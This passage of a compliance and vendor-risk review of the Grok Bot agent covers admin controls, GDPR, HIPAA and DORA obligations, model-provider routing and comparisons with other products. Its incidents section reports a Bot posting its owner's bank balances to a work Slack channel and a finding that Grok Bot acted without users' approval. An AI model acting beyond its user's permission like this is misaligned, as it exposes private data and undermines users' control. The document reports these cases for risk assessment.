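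| Network policy | Short allowlist, without OneDrive | Longer allowlist, with OneDrive | Ask a Bot in each group to open OneDrive's website. Only the second should succeed. |
| Apply to MCP servers | On | On | Repeat the test with the OneDrive connector. |
| Inference hook | Deny client codes | Deny client codes | Send an invented code and check that the Bot cannot proceed. Then take the security server offline and try an ordinary message. |
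| Enforced Auto Review | On; ask before submitting web forms | On; ask before submitting web forms | Ask a Bot to submit a form on an approved test site. It should ask for approval. |
| Local execution | Never allow | Ask every time | Ask a Bot to list the files on the desktop. |
| Cloud Agents | Off | Off | Ask a Bot to delegate a small coding task. |
| Action Recording and export | On | On | Find the test visits to OneDrive in the company's logging system. |
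| Message deletion | After 30 days | After 30 days | Check on day 32 that a test message has gone and that the audit log shows the deletion. |
| US data residency | Enrolled | Enrolled | None. Obtain written confirmation. |

The tests should use invented data and ordinary member accounts, since an administrator may have wider access. The administrator should run the hook in Shadow mode for a period before turning on blocking. If the codes have a regular format, such as two letters and five digits, the hook may also match harmless text, such as product numbers, and the administrator can check the audit log for those denials.

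Team Bots could undermine the separation between the groups. One of the 240 colleagues could add OneDrive files to a Team Bot, making them available in every teammate's chat with it. If only administrators can share Bots, the company can review each one first. In Slack channels and group chats, a Team Bot uses its own computer, and xAI's guide does not specify which group's network policy covers it. The consultancy should test separately which policy applies, or keep Team Bots out of channels that the records staff use.

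The main remaining risk is that one of the 60 staff pastes part of a record into chat. Only the hook could stop that text from reaching a model provider, and only if it contained a client code or something else the security server recognised. The consultancy would still need to train staff and give them a clear rule.

It should also repeat the tests about once a month, because the controls change quickly. Cursor's guide of 31 October did not include the blocked-sites mode, but xAI's guide did by 12 November. In the same period, the setting for sending web traffic through members' computers changed from a switch to three modes. Administrators can manage many of these controls through Cursor's Admin API, which makes it easier to reapply a known configuration.

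### Which controls reach the model provider

The last column concerns the request Cursor sends to a model provider. A control that does not apply to this request may still keep data out of it.

| Control | Plan | Default | Does it reach the call to the model provider? |
|---|---|---|---|
| On/off switch and group access | Enterprise | Off | Yes, blocked members cannot send requests from the app |
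| Privacy Mode | Teams and Enterprise | On | Partly, it limits training and retention but not the choice of provider |
| Connector policy | Teams and Enterprise; list of approved servers Enterprise only | Uses the team's existing Cursor policy | No |
| Network policy | Enterprise | Everything allowed | No |
| Apply to MCP servers | Enterprise | Off | No |
| Inference hooks | Enterprise, in beta | Not set up; new hooks start in Shadow mode | Yes, they can deny a request, but whether they can identify the provider is unconfirmed |
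| Enforced Auto Review | Enterprise | Off | No |
| Limit on local execution | Teams and Enterprise | Each member decides | No |
| Action Recording and export | Enterprise | Off | No |
| Automatic deletion | Enterprise | Off | No |
| US data residency | Enterprise | Not enrolled | Partly, it limits the location and may limit the models |

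## Checking the use against data protection law and customer contracts

Administrators cannot exclude a model provider from Grok Bot, so a company has to be able to justify sharing whatever its staff enter with every listed provider. Privacy law, financial regulation or a client's contract may prohibit that sharing. Much depends on the data, since a Bot that reads a client's personnel files raises far more legal questions than one that writes product copy from public web pages.

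### Authorising providers under the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the European Union's main privacy law. It distinguishes a controller, which decides why and how to use personal data, from a processor, which handles the data on the controller's behalf. A company that uses Grok Bot on its own customer records is normally the controller. Anysphere is its processor, and SpaceXAI and Anthropic are further processors when they serve requests.

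A provider that trained its own models on those records would probably become a controller too, and the company would then need a legal basis for giving the provider the data. In *Privacy and Term of Use of Grok Bot with Cursor account*, a forum thread from the August beta, yu-iskw asked whether xAI's general privacy policy applied to Grok Bot. Cursor replied that it did not, and that no model provider, "including xAI", trains on Grok Bot data when Privacy Mode is on. The reply is clearer than Cursor's help page, but it is not a contract term.

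Under Article 28 of the GDPR, a processor needs the controller's written authorisation before it brings in another processor. This authorisation can be specific, covering a named company for a particular job, or general, letting the processor add or replace processors as long as it tells the controller beforehand and leaves time to object. Anysphere's DPA uses general authorisation, so a new provider can start work if the customer does not respond.

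The main guidance on these chains is *Opinion 22/2024 on certain obligations following from the reliance on processor(s)* (2024) from the European Data Protection Board, which brings together Europe's national privacy regulators. The opinion is not law, but regulators are likely to follow it when they investigate a company. Cursor's notice terms fall short of it in places.

According to the EDPB, a processor should actively notify the controller of each change, so Anysphere's practice of updating a web page without telling customers is probably not enough. A customer should ask for notice by email.

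The DPA's exception for urgent changes gives the customer no chance to object in advance. European customers can argue that they are still entitled to written notice before a new sub-processor starts. The EU's standard contractual clauses, a set of fixed terms for sending data abroad, require that notice, and the DPA incorporates them and gives them priority over its own wording.

If a customer objects on the last day of the notice period, the two sides have another 30 days to settle the matter. The DPA implies, but does not state, that the new provider should receive no data during that time. A sentence in the order form would make this explicit.

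### What a company must know about each provider

The EDPB believes a controller should always have the name, address and contact person of every company in the chain, and a description of what each one does, however low the risk. It acknowledges that Article 28 does not say this explicitly. HSF Kramer's *EDPB Opinion How far down the supply chain do controller duties extend* says the EDPB's opinion appears to add significant burdens for controllers.

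The chain also includes any sub-processors that Anthropic adds, so Cursor would have to pass on their names. *Controllers, processors and subprocessors in chains*, published by the privacy professionals' association IAPP, also interprets the opinion as covering every company down the chain.

The controller must also check that each company offers "sufficient guarantees" that it will protect the data. The controller can rely on what Anysphere tells it and need not collect every contract between Anysphere and the providers. But the EDPB expects closer checks when the processing is high risk or the information seems incomplete or inaccurate. SpaceXAI's and Cursor's pages have contradicted each other this autumn about which models customers can see, so a controller with sensitive records has good reason to ask for those contracts. Anysphere must supply copies on request, though it can black out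 business secrets.

Certificates can provide some of the evidence. According to xAI, Anysphere holds certificates covering Grok Bot under ISO/IEC 27001, a standard for managing information security, and ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI. Neither certificate covers the systems of Anthropic or any other outside provider, so the company needs separate evidence for those.

### Whether a closed list of providers is enough

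A company could argue that it does not need to know which model served each request. Article 28 governs which processors may handle the data, and the company has approved every processor on the list, so any provider that receives a prompt is authorised. Anysphere must bind all these providers to the same level of protection and is liable for their failures. The EDPB also does not ask for a record of each request.

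This argument is sound for authorisation, provided that the company has assessed every provider for the most sensitive data its Bots can read. The company cannot approve Anthropic for HR files and SpaceXAI only for marketing, because Grok Bot doesn't let customers restrict providers by type of data. The argument also requires that no providers can be added to the list, and Anysphere's right to make urgent changes undermines that condition.

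The argument is weaker when someone asks where their data went. Article 15 of the GDPR lets people ask a company who has received their personal data. In a 2023 case about the Austrian postal service, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that they are entitled to the recipients' actual identities, unless the company cannot identify them or the request is clearly unfounded or excessive.

If one of the 300 people in the launch pack's customer records makes such a request, the company will know that SpaceXAI or Anthropic received the record, but not which. It could truthfully name both as possible recipients. That might not satisfy the ruling, because Cursor very probably has this information, and the EDPB considers that a controller should in principle always be able to retrieve recipients' names. The company should ask Anysphere, which promises in the DPA to give reasonable help with such requests.

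A company that corrects or erases someone's data must also tell each recipient under Article 19, unless that is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. Under zero data retention, providers hold little data to correct or erase, except material that their abuse checks have flagged. The simplest solution is for Anysphere to pass the notice to every listed provider.

Security breaches are harder to handle without model records. If Anthropic disclosed that an intruder had read some prompts sent to it, a Grok Bot customer without those records could not tell whether its own prompts were likely to be among them. The GDPR normally gives a controller 72 hours after learning of a breach to tell the regulator. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a 96-hour deadline that would apply only to high-risk breaches, so a reviewer should check which rule is in force. Article 28 does not require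 Anysphere to give customers a right to obtain model records, but negotiating that right would be prudent because the records would help with both breaches and access requests.

### Security and impact assessments

Article 32 of the GDPR requires security measures that suit the risk. It does not require any particular product feature, so a company without inference hooks or Action Recording is not automatically in breach. But a company that let Bots read personnel files with every setting at its permissive default would struggle to defend that choice. Self-serve Teams customers cannot turn on most of the stricter controls, so that plan is a poor fit for personnel files.

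Article 35 requires the company to complete a written data protection impact assessment before starting any use that is likely to create a high risk for people. Under guidelines from EU regulators, a use usually needs an assessment if it shows at least two of nine warning signs, which include new technology, sensitive data, large scale and data about employees.

By that test, a Bot that ranks job applicants needs an assessment, while one that books meeting rooms probably does not. The answer is less clear for a Bot with access to a whole inbox, because its owner cannot predict what will arrive. An assessment would be prudent in that case, even if the law does not require one.

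The assessment should assume that any listed provider may receive the data. It would then remain current after a switch from Claude to Grok, though a new company on the list should prompt a review. Anysphere offers reasonable help with assessments in its DPA. SpaceXSI (2026) charges by the hour for such help under its own DPA, so a team on The X Subscription has another reason to find out which agreement applies.

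### Sending European data to the United States

All of Grok Bot's hosted computers are in the United States, so European personal data leaves Europe as soon as a Bot saves it to one of them, whichever model does the work. The GDPR permits this if the company has a recognised legal mechanism. The two common ones are the EU-US Data Privacy Framework, which covers American companies that have certified themselves under it, and the standard contractual clauses.

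Cursor's DPA includes the standard contractual clauses, with an addendum for UK data, and also allows Anysphere to rely on the EU-US Data Privacy Framework. The EU's General Court upheld the Framework in September 2025, and the claimant appealed. A reviewer should check the status of the appeal and whether Anysphere is on the Framework's public list of participants. If the Framework were invalidated, the clauses would still be in place.

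Passing data from Anysphere to a model provider is a separate step. The DPA requires Anysphere to sign a processor-to-processor version of the clauses with each sub-processor it appoints outside Europe. According to the EDPB, the company that sends the data onward prepares the documents, but the controller must assess them and be able to show them to a regulator. The documents normally include an analysis of whether local law, such as government surveillance powers, would weaken the protection.

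Because the mix of models changes, the company needs this paperwork for every listed provider and every country where that provider may process prompts. US data residency would reduce the work to one country, but the transfer would still take place.

The DPA also has a small drafting error. It cites a "Schedule 4" for the list of sub-processors that the clauses call for, but it has three annexes and no schedules. The correct reference is almost certainly Annex 2. The error is unlikely to invalidate anything, but it is easy to correct before signing.

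### Health data in the United States

HIPAA applies to most US healthcare providers, health insurers and their contractors. Before a contractor handles identifiable patient information, it must sign a business associate agreement that limits its use of the information and requires safeguards. The contractor needs equivalent agreements with its own subcontractors. For Grok Bot, a hospital would need an agreement with Anysphere, and Anysphere would need one with every provider that might serve a request. These agreements would be necessary even if a provider promised zero retention, because it would still process the information.

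Cursor offers such an agreement to Enterprise customers, according to a September 2026 copy of its *HIPAA Business Associate Agreements*. The offer is probably newer than the February directory entry in which Cursor answered "no" on HIPAA. The agreement covers only "Eligible Services", and the published list includes the code editor, Cloud Agents and the iPhone app, but not Grok Bot.

In the Cursor forum post *Can Grok bot be HIPAA Compliant later down the line?*, NIEREIN asked whether the agreement covered Grok Bot and, if not, whether a customer could negotiate coverage. Cursor referred the question to its sales team. A healthcare organisation should therefore keep patient information out of Grok Bot unless its signed agreement names the product.

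Naming the product would not be enough, because the model must also be eligible. Cursor lists eligible models in a guide that customers have to request. A developer can pick one of these models in the code editor but not in Grok Bot. The hospital could therefore comply only if every model that Grok Bot might use were eligible, or if Anysphere promised to send the hospital's requests only to eligible models.

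A hospital's own business associate agreement with a model company would not cover patient data sent through Grok Bot. Anthropic's *Business Associate Agreements (BAA) for Commercial Customers* describes coverage for organisations that use Claude directly, but Grok Bot's prompts reach Anthropic through Cursor's account, so Cursor's maker, Anysphere, would need the agreement. According to SpaceXSI's *Enterprise FAQs*, the company offers a business associate agreement only "under some circumstances", after a questionnaire. OpenAI, which used to supply Cursor, also requires a signed agreement before a customer sends patient information to its API.

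Cloud Agents' eligible status could mislead customers. A developer with an agreement in place may be able to start a Cloud Agent directly on a task that involves patient information. But if a Bot hands over the same task, the information has already passed through Grok Bot, which the agreement does not cover.

In January 2025, the US health department proposed stricter security rules that would require organisations to obtain written confirmation of their contractors' safeguards every year. A reviewer should check whether the rules are now final, but an agreement is needed either way.

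### Financial firms in the European Union

Banks, insurers and investment firms in the EU must also follow the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025. It governs their technology suppliers whether or not personal data is involved. The strictest rules cover "critical or important functions", whose failure would seriously harm the firm's finances, services or legal compliance. A Bot that drafts marketing copy would not normally support such a function, but one that reconciles customers' payments might.

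Even for the marketing Bot, a firm's contract must name the countries where the supplier and its subcontractors provide the service and process data, and the supplier must give notice before changing them. Anysphere's DPA names no countries, and without US data residency, model providers may process prompts outside the US. A bank would probably need to add a clause on locations before any use.

A further EU regulation, in force since July 2025, covers subcontracting for critical or important functions. The firm must assess the chain of subcontractors before signing, and the contract must specify what the supplier may subcontract and on what conditions. The supplier must notify the firm before a material change and can go ahead only if the firm approves or does not object within the notice period. Cursor's normal notice process comes close to this, but its exception for urgent changes conflicts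 with it.

Audit rights are another obstacle. DORA calls for the firm and its regulators to have unrestricted rights of access and inspection when a supplier supports a critical or important function. Anysphere requires 30 days' notice and agreement on the scope before a customer's yearly audit. It allows another audit after a data breach or at a regulator's request, but its standard terms still don't give the unrestricted rights DORA calls for.

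A closed list of authorised companies is also less useful under DORA than under the GDPR, because DORA requires firms to consider whether they depend too heavily on one supplier. An outage at Anthropic would affect a bank far more if Claude handled 95% of the bank's requests than if it handled 20%. The list does not include each company's share of requests, and Grok Bot's usage records no longer show it.

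### A client contract with three named sub-processors

Suppose a consultancy studies staffing levels for a client and holds the client's employee records. The client is the controller and the consultancy is its processor, so Anysphere would be a sub-processor. The contract permits three named sub-processors: Microsoft for file storage, a survey company and a translation agency. The consultancy must give 30 days' notice before adding any other.

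The consultancy's staff are not allowed to put those records into Grok Bot today. Anysphere is not one of the three companies, and it would receive the files as soon as someone attached them. Adding Anysphere alone would not be enough, because the EDPB also counts every company further down the chain as a processor. The table shows how the answer changes with the client's approval.

| What the client has approved | May staff use the files? | Reason |
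|---|---|---|
| The three original companies | No | Anysphere would receive the files without approval |
| Anysphere, SpaceXAI and Anthropic | Almost certainly not | Other companies on Cursor's list, such as the owner of the hosted computers' hardware, could receive them |
| Every company on a dated copy of Cursor's list | Yes, for now | Anysphere could make an urgent change before the client had notice |
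| The same list, with a promise from Anysphere of 45 days' notice and no urgent changes | Yes | The consultancy has time to notify the client of each change |

To get the wider approval, the consultancy would send the client the full list and wait 30 days. The contract determines whether silence counts as consent. If the client has to approve each company specifically, the EDPB treats an unanswered request as a refusal.

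Anysphere's notice period of 30 business days is about 42 calendar days, so the consultancy has 12 days to notice a company added later to the list and tell the client. If Anysphere listed a company on Monday 4 January 2027, its notice period would end around 15 February, and the consultancy would have to write to the client by 16 January. Someone who checked the list once a month could easily miss that date. The client could also object on the last day, leaving the consultancy almost no time to object to Anysphere.

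The 30 days' notice may be impossible to guarantee further down the chain. SpaceXAI gives 15 days' notice of its new sub-processors under its published business terms. If Anysphere receives the same notice, it cannot give the consultancy 30 days. The client contract should therefore specify how far down the chain the notice duty extends.

The consultancy also has to impose data protection terms on Anysphere that match the client's in substance. If the client requires notice of a breach within 24 hours, Anysphere's 48-hour deadline is too long. Anysphere's DPA also describes its customer as the controller, which the consultancy is not. SpaceXAI's DPA allows the customer to be either a controller or a processor, so Anysphere could reasonably agree to amend its DPA to do the same.

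A written term from either the client or Anysphere could change the answer. The client could approve every company on a dated copy of the list for use with Grok Bot and accept Anysphere's notice terms, including those for urgent changes. Alternatively, Anysphere could promise in the order form to send the consultancy's Grok Bot requests only to companies the client has approved, and to add another only after 45 days' notice by email. The extra 15 days would give the consultancy time to pass on the notice and any objection. In an emergency, Anysphere would have to suspend the consultancy's Bots rather than use an unapproved provider.

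The client's amendment is the more realistic option because it needs only a signature. For the other option, Anysphere would need a way to restrict one customer's requests to fixed providers.

Removing the employees' names might not be enough. If nobody could identify the employees from what remained, the sub-processor clause might no longer apply. But the files would still be the client's confidential information, and most consulting contracts separately limit who can receive it. The consultancy should not let anyone use Grok Bot for that client's work until one of the written terms is in place.

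## What has gone wrong so far, and how it was noticed

Contracts and settings protect data only if the software sends it where the documentation says. In July 2026, a month before Grok Bot launched, SpaceXAI's coding agent sent data elsewhere. In October a Bot posted its owner's bank balances at work, and in November researchers found confidential records in public apps built with Grok.

None of these incidents involves data that Grok Bot sent to Anthropic, Midjourney or Suno. They are evidence about how SpaceXAI handles customer data and about the computer that a user's Bots share, but only indirect evidence about model routing.

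### The Grok Build uploads

Grok Build is a coding agent that developers run on their own machines. Many chose it because it was the easiest way to use Grok 4.5, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *Grok’s CLI caught uploading all your local files to the cloud*. Any such agent has to send some code to a model, but xAI had marketed this one as not transmitting code, as The Next Web's *Grok Build was uploading entire Git repositories to xAI’s cloud* points out.

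On 12 July an independent researcher published evidence that the tool was sending whole projects. *What xAI's Grok Build CLI Actually Sends to xAI* (cereblab, 2026) describes running version 0.2.93 on a consumer account and recording its traffic through a proxy that could decrypt each request. The researcher put a unique marker in each test file, so a marker in the traffic identified the file it came from.

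The tool sent data by two routes. One carried requests to the model, including any files the agent had read. The other copied the project to a Google Cloud storage area that the company controlled. In a test on a 12 GB project that the agent never read, the model requests totalled 192 KB. The storage uploads had reached about 5.5 GB, roughly 27,800 times as much, when cereblab stopped recording. (Press reports give 5.1 GB because they use larger, binary units.)

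In the clearest test, the researcher, cereblab, told the agent to reply "OK" and open no files, but the tool still uploaded the whole project. Cereblab rebuilt the project from the captured upload, including a marked file that the agent had not opened and the full history of changes. A second project gave the same result. Uploading the history is a risk because it can contain a password that a developer deleted years ago.

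Turning off the training setting, "Improve the model", restricted how the company could use the code but did not stop the uploads. Cursor's Privacy Mode has a similar limitation.

cereblab did not show that SpaceXAI trained on the code or that its staff read it. But the uploads were not a technical necessity. In the researcher's comparison, which The Hacker News (2026) reported, the rival tools Claude Code and Codex sent no copy of the whole project.

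#### What the company said and did

The uploads stopped on 13 July. cereblab repeated the test six times on the same version and saw no uploads, because SpaceXAI had changed a setting on its servers. According to The Hacker News, a later version still contained the upload code, so the company could restart the uploads without customers installing anything.

SpaceXAI responded on X and did not issue a security advisory. Musk promised that all user data uploaded before then would be "completely and utterly deleted". According to Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information*, the company said it never stores code or trace data from any customer that has a zero-retention agreement. Axios noted that it was unclear how many users were affected, how long the company had stored the data, whether anyone had accessed it and how customers could verify the deletion.

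The statement about zero retention covers only what SpaceXAI kept, not what the tool sent. It would still be true if the company's servers had received an enterprise customer's code and immediately discarded it. The findings neither confirm nor contradict the statement, because cereblab tested consumer accounts. The company also pointed consumers to a privacy command, but the researcher found that this too affected only retention.

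Around 15 July the company published Grok Build's source code. Willison (2026) had still seen no official explanation for the uploads when he wrote *xai-org/grok-build, now open source*. He quoted a user who reported that the tool had uploaded a whole home directory, including login keys and a password manager's database. Outsiders can use the published code to check what the tool can send, but not what instructions it receives from SpaceXAI's servers or what happens to the data afterwards.

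An organisation whose developers used Grok Build before 13 July should replace every password and key that was in the projects they used it on, including any that remain only in a project's history. Deleting the uploaded copies would not make those credentials safe again.

cereblab could catch the uploads because Grok Build ran on the researcher's own machine. A Grok Bot customer cannot repeat the test, because Cursor's servers send the prompts and the customer has nowhere to put a proxy. An inference hook is the nearest substitute. It would show the text of a prompt, but not a separate copy that Cursor or SpaceXAI sent to storage.

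### Bank balances in a company Slack

In early October, Shane Mac, a tech founder and investor, wrote on X that an AI agent had posted his personal bank balances in his company's Slack, "As me". The agent was a Grok Bot. *Man Says He Was Mortified When His AI Agent Posted His Bank* (Tangermann, 2026) describes the post as a "monthly financial audit" that covered card payments and the cost of a home gym. The post went to a channel for the company's executives. When Mac complained, the Bot replied that it would check the channel and delete the message if it was still there.

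Mac said the leak happened "last Thursday", probably 1 October. SpaceXAI had announced a way to connect bank, card and investment accounts to Grok Bot on 26 September, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Grok Bot's Finance Integration Puts AI Inside Your Bank and Brokerage* (2026). The timing is consistent with Mac having used this connection, but that is not confirmed.

*Grok Bot leaks CEO’s bank data across company Slack* (Ancell, 2026) links the leak to agents sharing one cloud computer. This is plausible, since a user's Bots share files and logins, but the main public evidence is Mac's account and his screenshots, not a technical investigation. The shared computer could explain how a Bot got the balances, but not why it posted them to that channel. It is unclear whether Auto Review was on, or how SpaceXAI responded to Mac.

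SpaceXAI promised in its August launch post that Bots would "only come back when something needs your approval". That does not necessarily cover messages to colleagues. An Enterprise administrator can require approval before a Bot posts to Slack, and a company on any plan can forbid staff from connecting personal bank accounts to a Bot they use for work.

Musk had also encouraged users to try Grok Bot with their finances. On 26 August he told an X user who was considering it, "If Grok Bot messes up, we will make you whole", as reported in Benzinga's *Elon Musk Just Made a Wild Promise to User* (2026). A company should not rely on that reply, because the Grok Bot Terms make the customer responsible for almost everything a Bot does, and payment cannot reverse a disclosure to colleagues.

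### Confidential records in public apps

Grok Build is also the name of an app builder inside the Grok chatbot. It turns a written request into a working web app and can publish it at its own address. On 10 November the security firm Claroc reported that most of the published apps it had found were open to anyone.

*Researchers found 35,578 Grok-built apps open to strangers* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that Claroc found 37,571 apps online, of which 35,578 (94.7%) opened without sign-in. Most were harmless, such as games and calculators. Claroc estimated that about one in ten contained internal or sensitive information and that 650 to 800 held private data. KIberblick's *Grok Build* (2026) notes that the second estimate is a projection from a sample. The exposed material included a list of more than 3,500 hospital employees, an intensive care patient's clinical briefing and 18 passwords in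 plain text.

The main cause was that Claroc selected "Anyone with the link" by default when it published an app from a paid account. The addresses look random, but looking one up leaves records in the DNS, the internet's address system, and strangers can search some of those records. A creator who sent the link to three colleagues could therefore have exposed the app to everyone.

Adding a sign-in page did not always protect the records. Claroc had Grok build a customer list for a four-person sales team, with Google sign-in. An uninvited account could still read, change and delete the records, because the app checked who the visitor was but not whether that person belonged to the team.

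According to 凤凰网's *Grok Build被曝数据暴露* (2026), SpaceXAI replied that apps stay private until their creators share them, that publishing takes several steps, and that its employees' accounts default to "Only you". But staff at SpaceXAI and X had built 24 of the open apps, including a sales map of 594 customer accounts. Either they had changed the setting or the default was introduced later.

The company took down those 24 apps after Claroc reported them. As of 12 November, it was not known to have changed the default for other users or secured their apps. According to a post that Popular AI reproduces, Meta's team had a similar problem in October with items shared from its Muse agent and disabled sharing immediately.

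These apps are separate from Grok Bot, but an organisation that buys The X Subscription for its Bots probably gets the app builder too. The organisation should tell staff whether they may use it to publish apps.

### Security reports about Grok Bot in November

According to Ubergizmo's *A Bug Or A Feature?* (2026), the security researcher Ido Hoorvitch found that Grok Bot took actions without users' approval and reported this on 4 November. Eight days later, a switch that lets administrators turn the behaviour off appeared in the Cursor dashboard, though SpaceXAI did not respond to requests for comment.

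Another security firm, Profero, disclosed a serious weakness in Grok Bot earlier in November. קאהאן (2026), in *שלושה מחקרים ישראליים, שורה של מחדלים*, reports that Profero had told the company about it on 24 August and that it was still open more than 75 days and 240 updates later. SpaceXAI was therefore releasing about three updates a day while the weakness remained. The timeline is Profero's own, and a weakness is not proof that anyone stole data. A reviewer should still ask Cursor to confirm in writing that it has fixed the problem, and when.

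The company acted much faster on Grok Build, where the uploads stopped a day after cereblab published. Changing a server setting is easier than repairing a security weakness, so the two cases are not fully comparable. But the difference in speed is a good reason to ask how quickly Cursor commits to fixing problems that researchers report privately.

### Why these cases say little about outside providers

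The Grok Build uploads went to SpaceXAI's own storage. Google supplied the storage service but was not acting as a model provider. In Mac's case, some model must have processed the balances to write the audit, so SpaceXAI or an outside provider received them. However, the reported leak was the message in Slack.

The closest case involving a provider is a policy change rather than a leak. Anthropic introduced a 30-day retention rule for its Fable models even though several enterprise customers had zero-retention agreements, according to Axios. A new model can therefore come with different retention terms from the one it replaces.

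None of these cases is a provider incident, but that is only weak reassurance. SpaceXAI announced the routing two months ago, and Grok Bot's usage records no longer name the model, so a customer whose confidential text appeared somewhere unexpected would struggle to trace it to a provider.

### Signs a customer could have watched for

Upload volume was the clearest sign in the Grok Build case. A company could notice gigabytes leaving a laptop during a small coding task without decrypting anything, as long as it measured all the laptop's traffic. cereblab first monitored a single program, saw less than 1 MB and wrongly concluded that the large uploads had failed. A separate process was sending the data, some of it directly to Google's addresses. Disk space was another clue, because the tool stored temporary copies of about 3 GB and could fill the disk.

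For Grok Bot, this check works only on members' own machines. It could show that a Bot is uploading many local files, but not what the hosted computer or Cursor's servers send elsewhere.

Unexpected posts are harder to detect automatically because a Bot can post under its user's name. A search for messages from bot accounts would have missed Mac's messages. Companies can adapt cereblab's markers instead. An administrator could have one Bot save a file containing an invented account number, set a Slack alert for that number, and then give the user's other Bots ordinary work. If the number appears there, material has crossed from one job to another. The test exposes no real data. Enterprise customers can also compare the exported Action Recording with the connected app's log and ask users about any activity they do not recognise.

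The owner of a published app can check it in a minute by opening its address in a private browser window while signed out and making sure that neither the page nor its data loads. If the app has a sign-in page, the owner should also try an uninvited account.

Grok Build 0.2.93 uploaded whole projects one day and none the next, with no change in version number. A customer could have noticed only by repeating the same test. For Grok Bot, an administrator can keep a few fixed tasks that use invented data, run them every month and save the results with the date and app version. If a Bot starts opening different apps or requesting fewer approvals while the version stays the same, the administrator should ask Cursor what changed on its servers.

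## Deciding whether to adopt Grok Bot, and on what conditions

Many business products now send customers' text to outside AI models, so a reviewer can compare Grok Bot with other vendors' products. The most important points to compare are whether the vendor names the providers, whether a customer can exclude one, whether records show which model did the work, and what data the providers keep.

### How other products handle outside models

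#### Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in Microsoft's office software, can use Anthropic's models as well as OpenAI's. Microsoft treats Anthropic as a sub-processor under its own DPA and lets an administrator turn off Anthropic's models for the whole organisation. These models are on by default for most commercial customers, but off by default in the European Union, the UK and the countries of the European Free Trade Association, such as Norway and Switzerland.

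The European default probably reflects where the data goes. Anthropic's models are outside the EU Data Boundary, Microsoft's commitment to process European customers' data in Europe. The analyst firm Directions on Microsoft (2026) reports that Copilot data sent to Anthropic goes to Amazon or Google data centres, mainly in the United States.

Administrators can also limit a provider to chosen people or groups. Microsoft applies these limits to the whole provider, so a law firm that has excluded Anthropic does not have to update the setting whenever Anthropic releases a model. People without access to a provider may lose features that depend on it.

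Copilot's audit log includes the model's name, version and provider, and the files that Copilot opened. Microsoft keeps these records for 180 days by default. If a client asked whether Claude had processed its contract last month, an administrator could search the log for the answer.

Microsoft has a separate Anthropic setting for Copilot in Word, Excel and PowerPoint. It is on by default for European organisations that joined after 25 March 2026, and an administrator who checks only the main switch could miss it.

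Defaults can also change quickly. On 9 July, Microsoft's *OpenAI models will soon be available as a subprocessor* (2026) gave administrators 15 days to opt out before Copilot could start using models on OpenAI's own servers. Cursor's period is longer, at 30 business days, but Cursor does not promise an email in its DPA, whereas Microsoft lets customers subscribe to notifications of changes to its sub-processor list.

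#### GitHub Copilot

GitHub Copilot is a coding assistant from GitHub, a Microsoft company. GitHub publishes a page listing the available models, the companies that host them and the data terms. Claude models, for example, run on servers belonging to Anthropic, Amazon and Google. GitHub's zero-retention agreement with Anthropic covers finished features but not some still in preview.

Administrators can turn individual models in Copilot on or off. Copilot's Auto mode chooses a model for the user and, according to GitHub's *Auto model selection is now in VS Code* (2025), follows every model policy that administrators set. A product can therefore choose models automatically and still enforce an allowlist.

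Excluding a whole provider takes more care in GitHub Copilot than in Microsoft 365, because the setting applies to individual models. Since 26 August, a new model has followed the organisation's default policy until an administrator configures it, according to GitHub's *About default availability of Copilot models*. If a company has disabled every existing Claude model, the next one could still be enabled unless the company has also turned off the default policy. Models outside GitHub's retention agreement, such as Claude Fable 5, stay off until an administrator enables them.

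GitHub also improved its records this year. Administrators' usage reports used to label some activity only as "Auto". In March, GitHub's *Copilot usage metrics now resolve auto model selection to actual models* (2026) announced that the reports would name the model instead, partly to help with compliance and audits. The reports give totals, so they might show that a developer used Claude but not which file Claude read. GitHub's *About Copilot auto model selection* says users can see which model produced each response.

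GitHub added the model names less than six months after it brought Auto to business customers in VS Code, a code editor. Grok Bot's records, by contrast, used to show the model's name but began hiding it this autumn.

#### Grafana Assistant

Grafana Assistant answers engineers' questions about the monitoring data from their systems. As with Grok Bot, the vendor picks the provider and customers cannot change it. But Grafana Labs' *Privacy and security* lists the possible providers in a table. Chat requests go to Anthropic, Google Vertex AI or Amazon Bedrock, none of which retains the data or trains on it. Web searches go to Tavily, which does not keep search terms beyond the day it processes them.

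A reviewer can approve this arrangement without knowing which provider handled each request, because only three providers handle chat and all have the same terms. The Assistant also has a narrower job than Grok Bot, and monitoring data usually reveals less about people than an inbox does.

ThoughtSpot, which makes data analysis software, is similar, but its *Spotter security* also lists what the company's assistant sends to a model, including the user's question, column names and sample values from the data. SpaceXAI has published no comparable list for Grok Bot.

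#### Cursor's Auto mode

Cursor's automatic mode, Auto, is less open than GitHub's. It offers no way to block a model, and Cursor does not share the list of models it uses, according to the reply in *Which Models used in Auto mode?*. Users can avoid a model only by turning Auto off and picking another by hand, which Grok Bot does not allow. The reply dates from March 2026 at the latest, so an administrator should check whether Cursor has since added controls to Auto.

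| Product | Does the vendor name the providers? | Can a customer exclude one? | Do records show the model? | What do providers keep? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | Yes | Yes, for everyone or for chosen groups | Yes, in the audit log | Microsoft's DPA applies; preview models with extra retention are off by default |
| GitHub Copilot | Yes, for each model | Yes, by disabling all its models | Yes, in usage totals and with each response | Nothing under the OpenAI and Anthropic agreements, with some exceptions |
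| Grafana Assistant | Yes | No | Not documented | Nothing from chat |
| Cursor Auto | Only through the sub-processor list | No, but users can pick a model by hand | Unconfirmed | Nothing under Cursor's agreements, with exceptions |
| Grok Bot | Only through the sub-processor list | No | No | Nothing under Cursor's agreements, with exceptions |

Grok Bot chooses the model itself, as is common, and its retention promise is similar to its competitors'. Its weakness is that customers cannot exclude a provider or find out afterwards which one they used. Both Copilot products show that a vendor can offer those controls while using several companies' models, but neither is a direct substitute for Grok Bot, which has its own persistent computer and works on almost any website.

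### Who already uses Grok Bot

SpaceXAI said on 3 September that "thousands of organizations" had adopted Grok Bot, and named Legora (AI software for lawyers), Supermicro (servers) and ServiceTitan (software for tradespeople) as examples. It did not say what counted as adoption. Eight days earlier, it had opened Grok Bot to every Cursor Teams plan with no action needed from administrators, so the count may include teams in which only one person tried the app.

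The same post mentions "[millions]" of Bots. The square brackets are in the original and look like a leftover placeholder, so the number deserves little weight.

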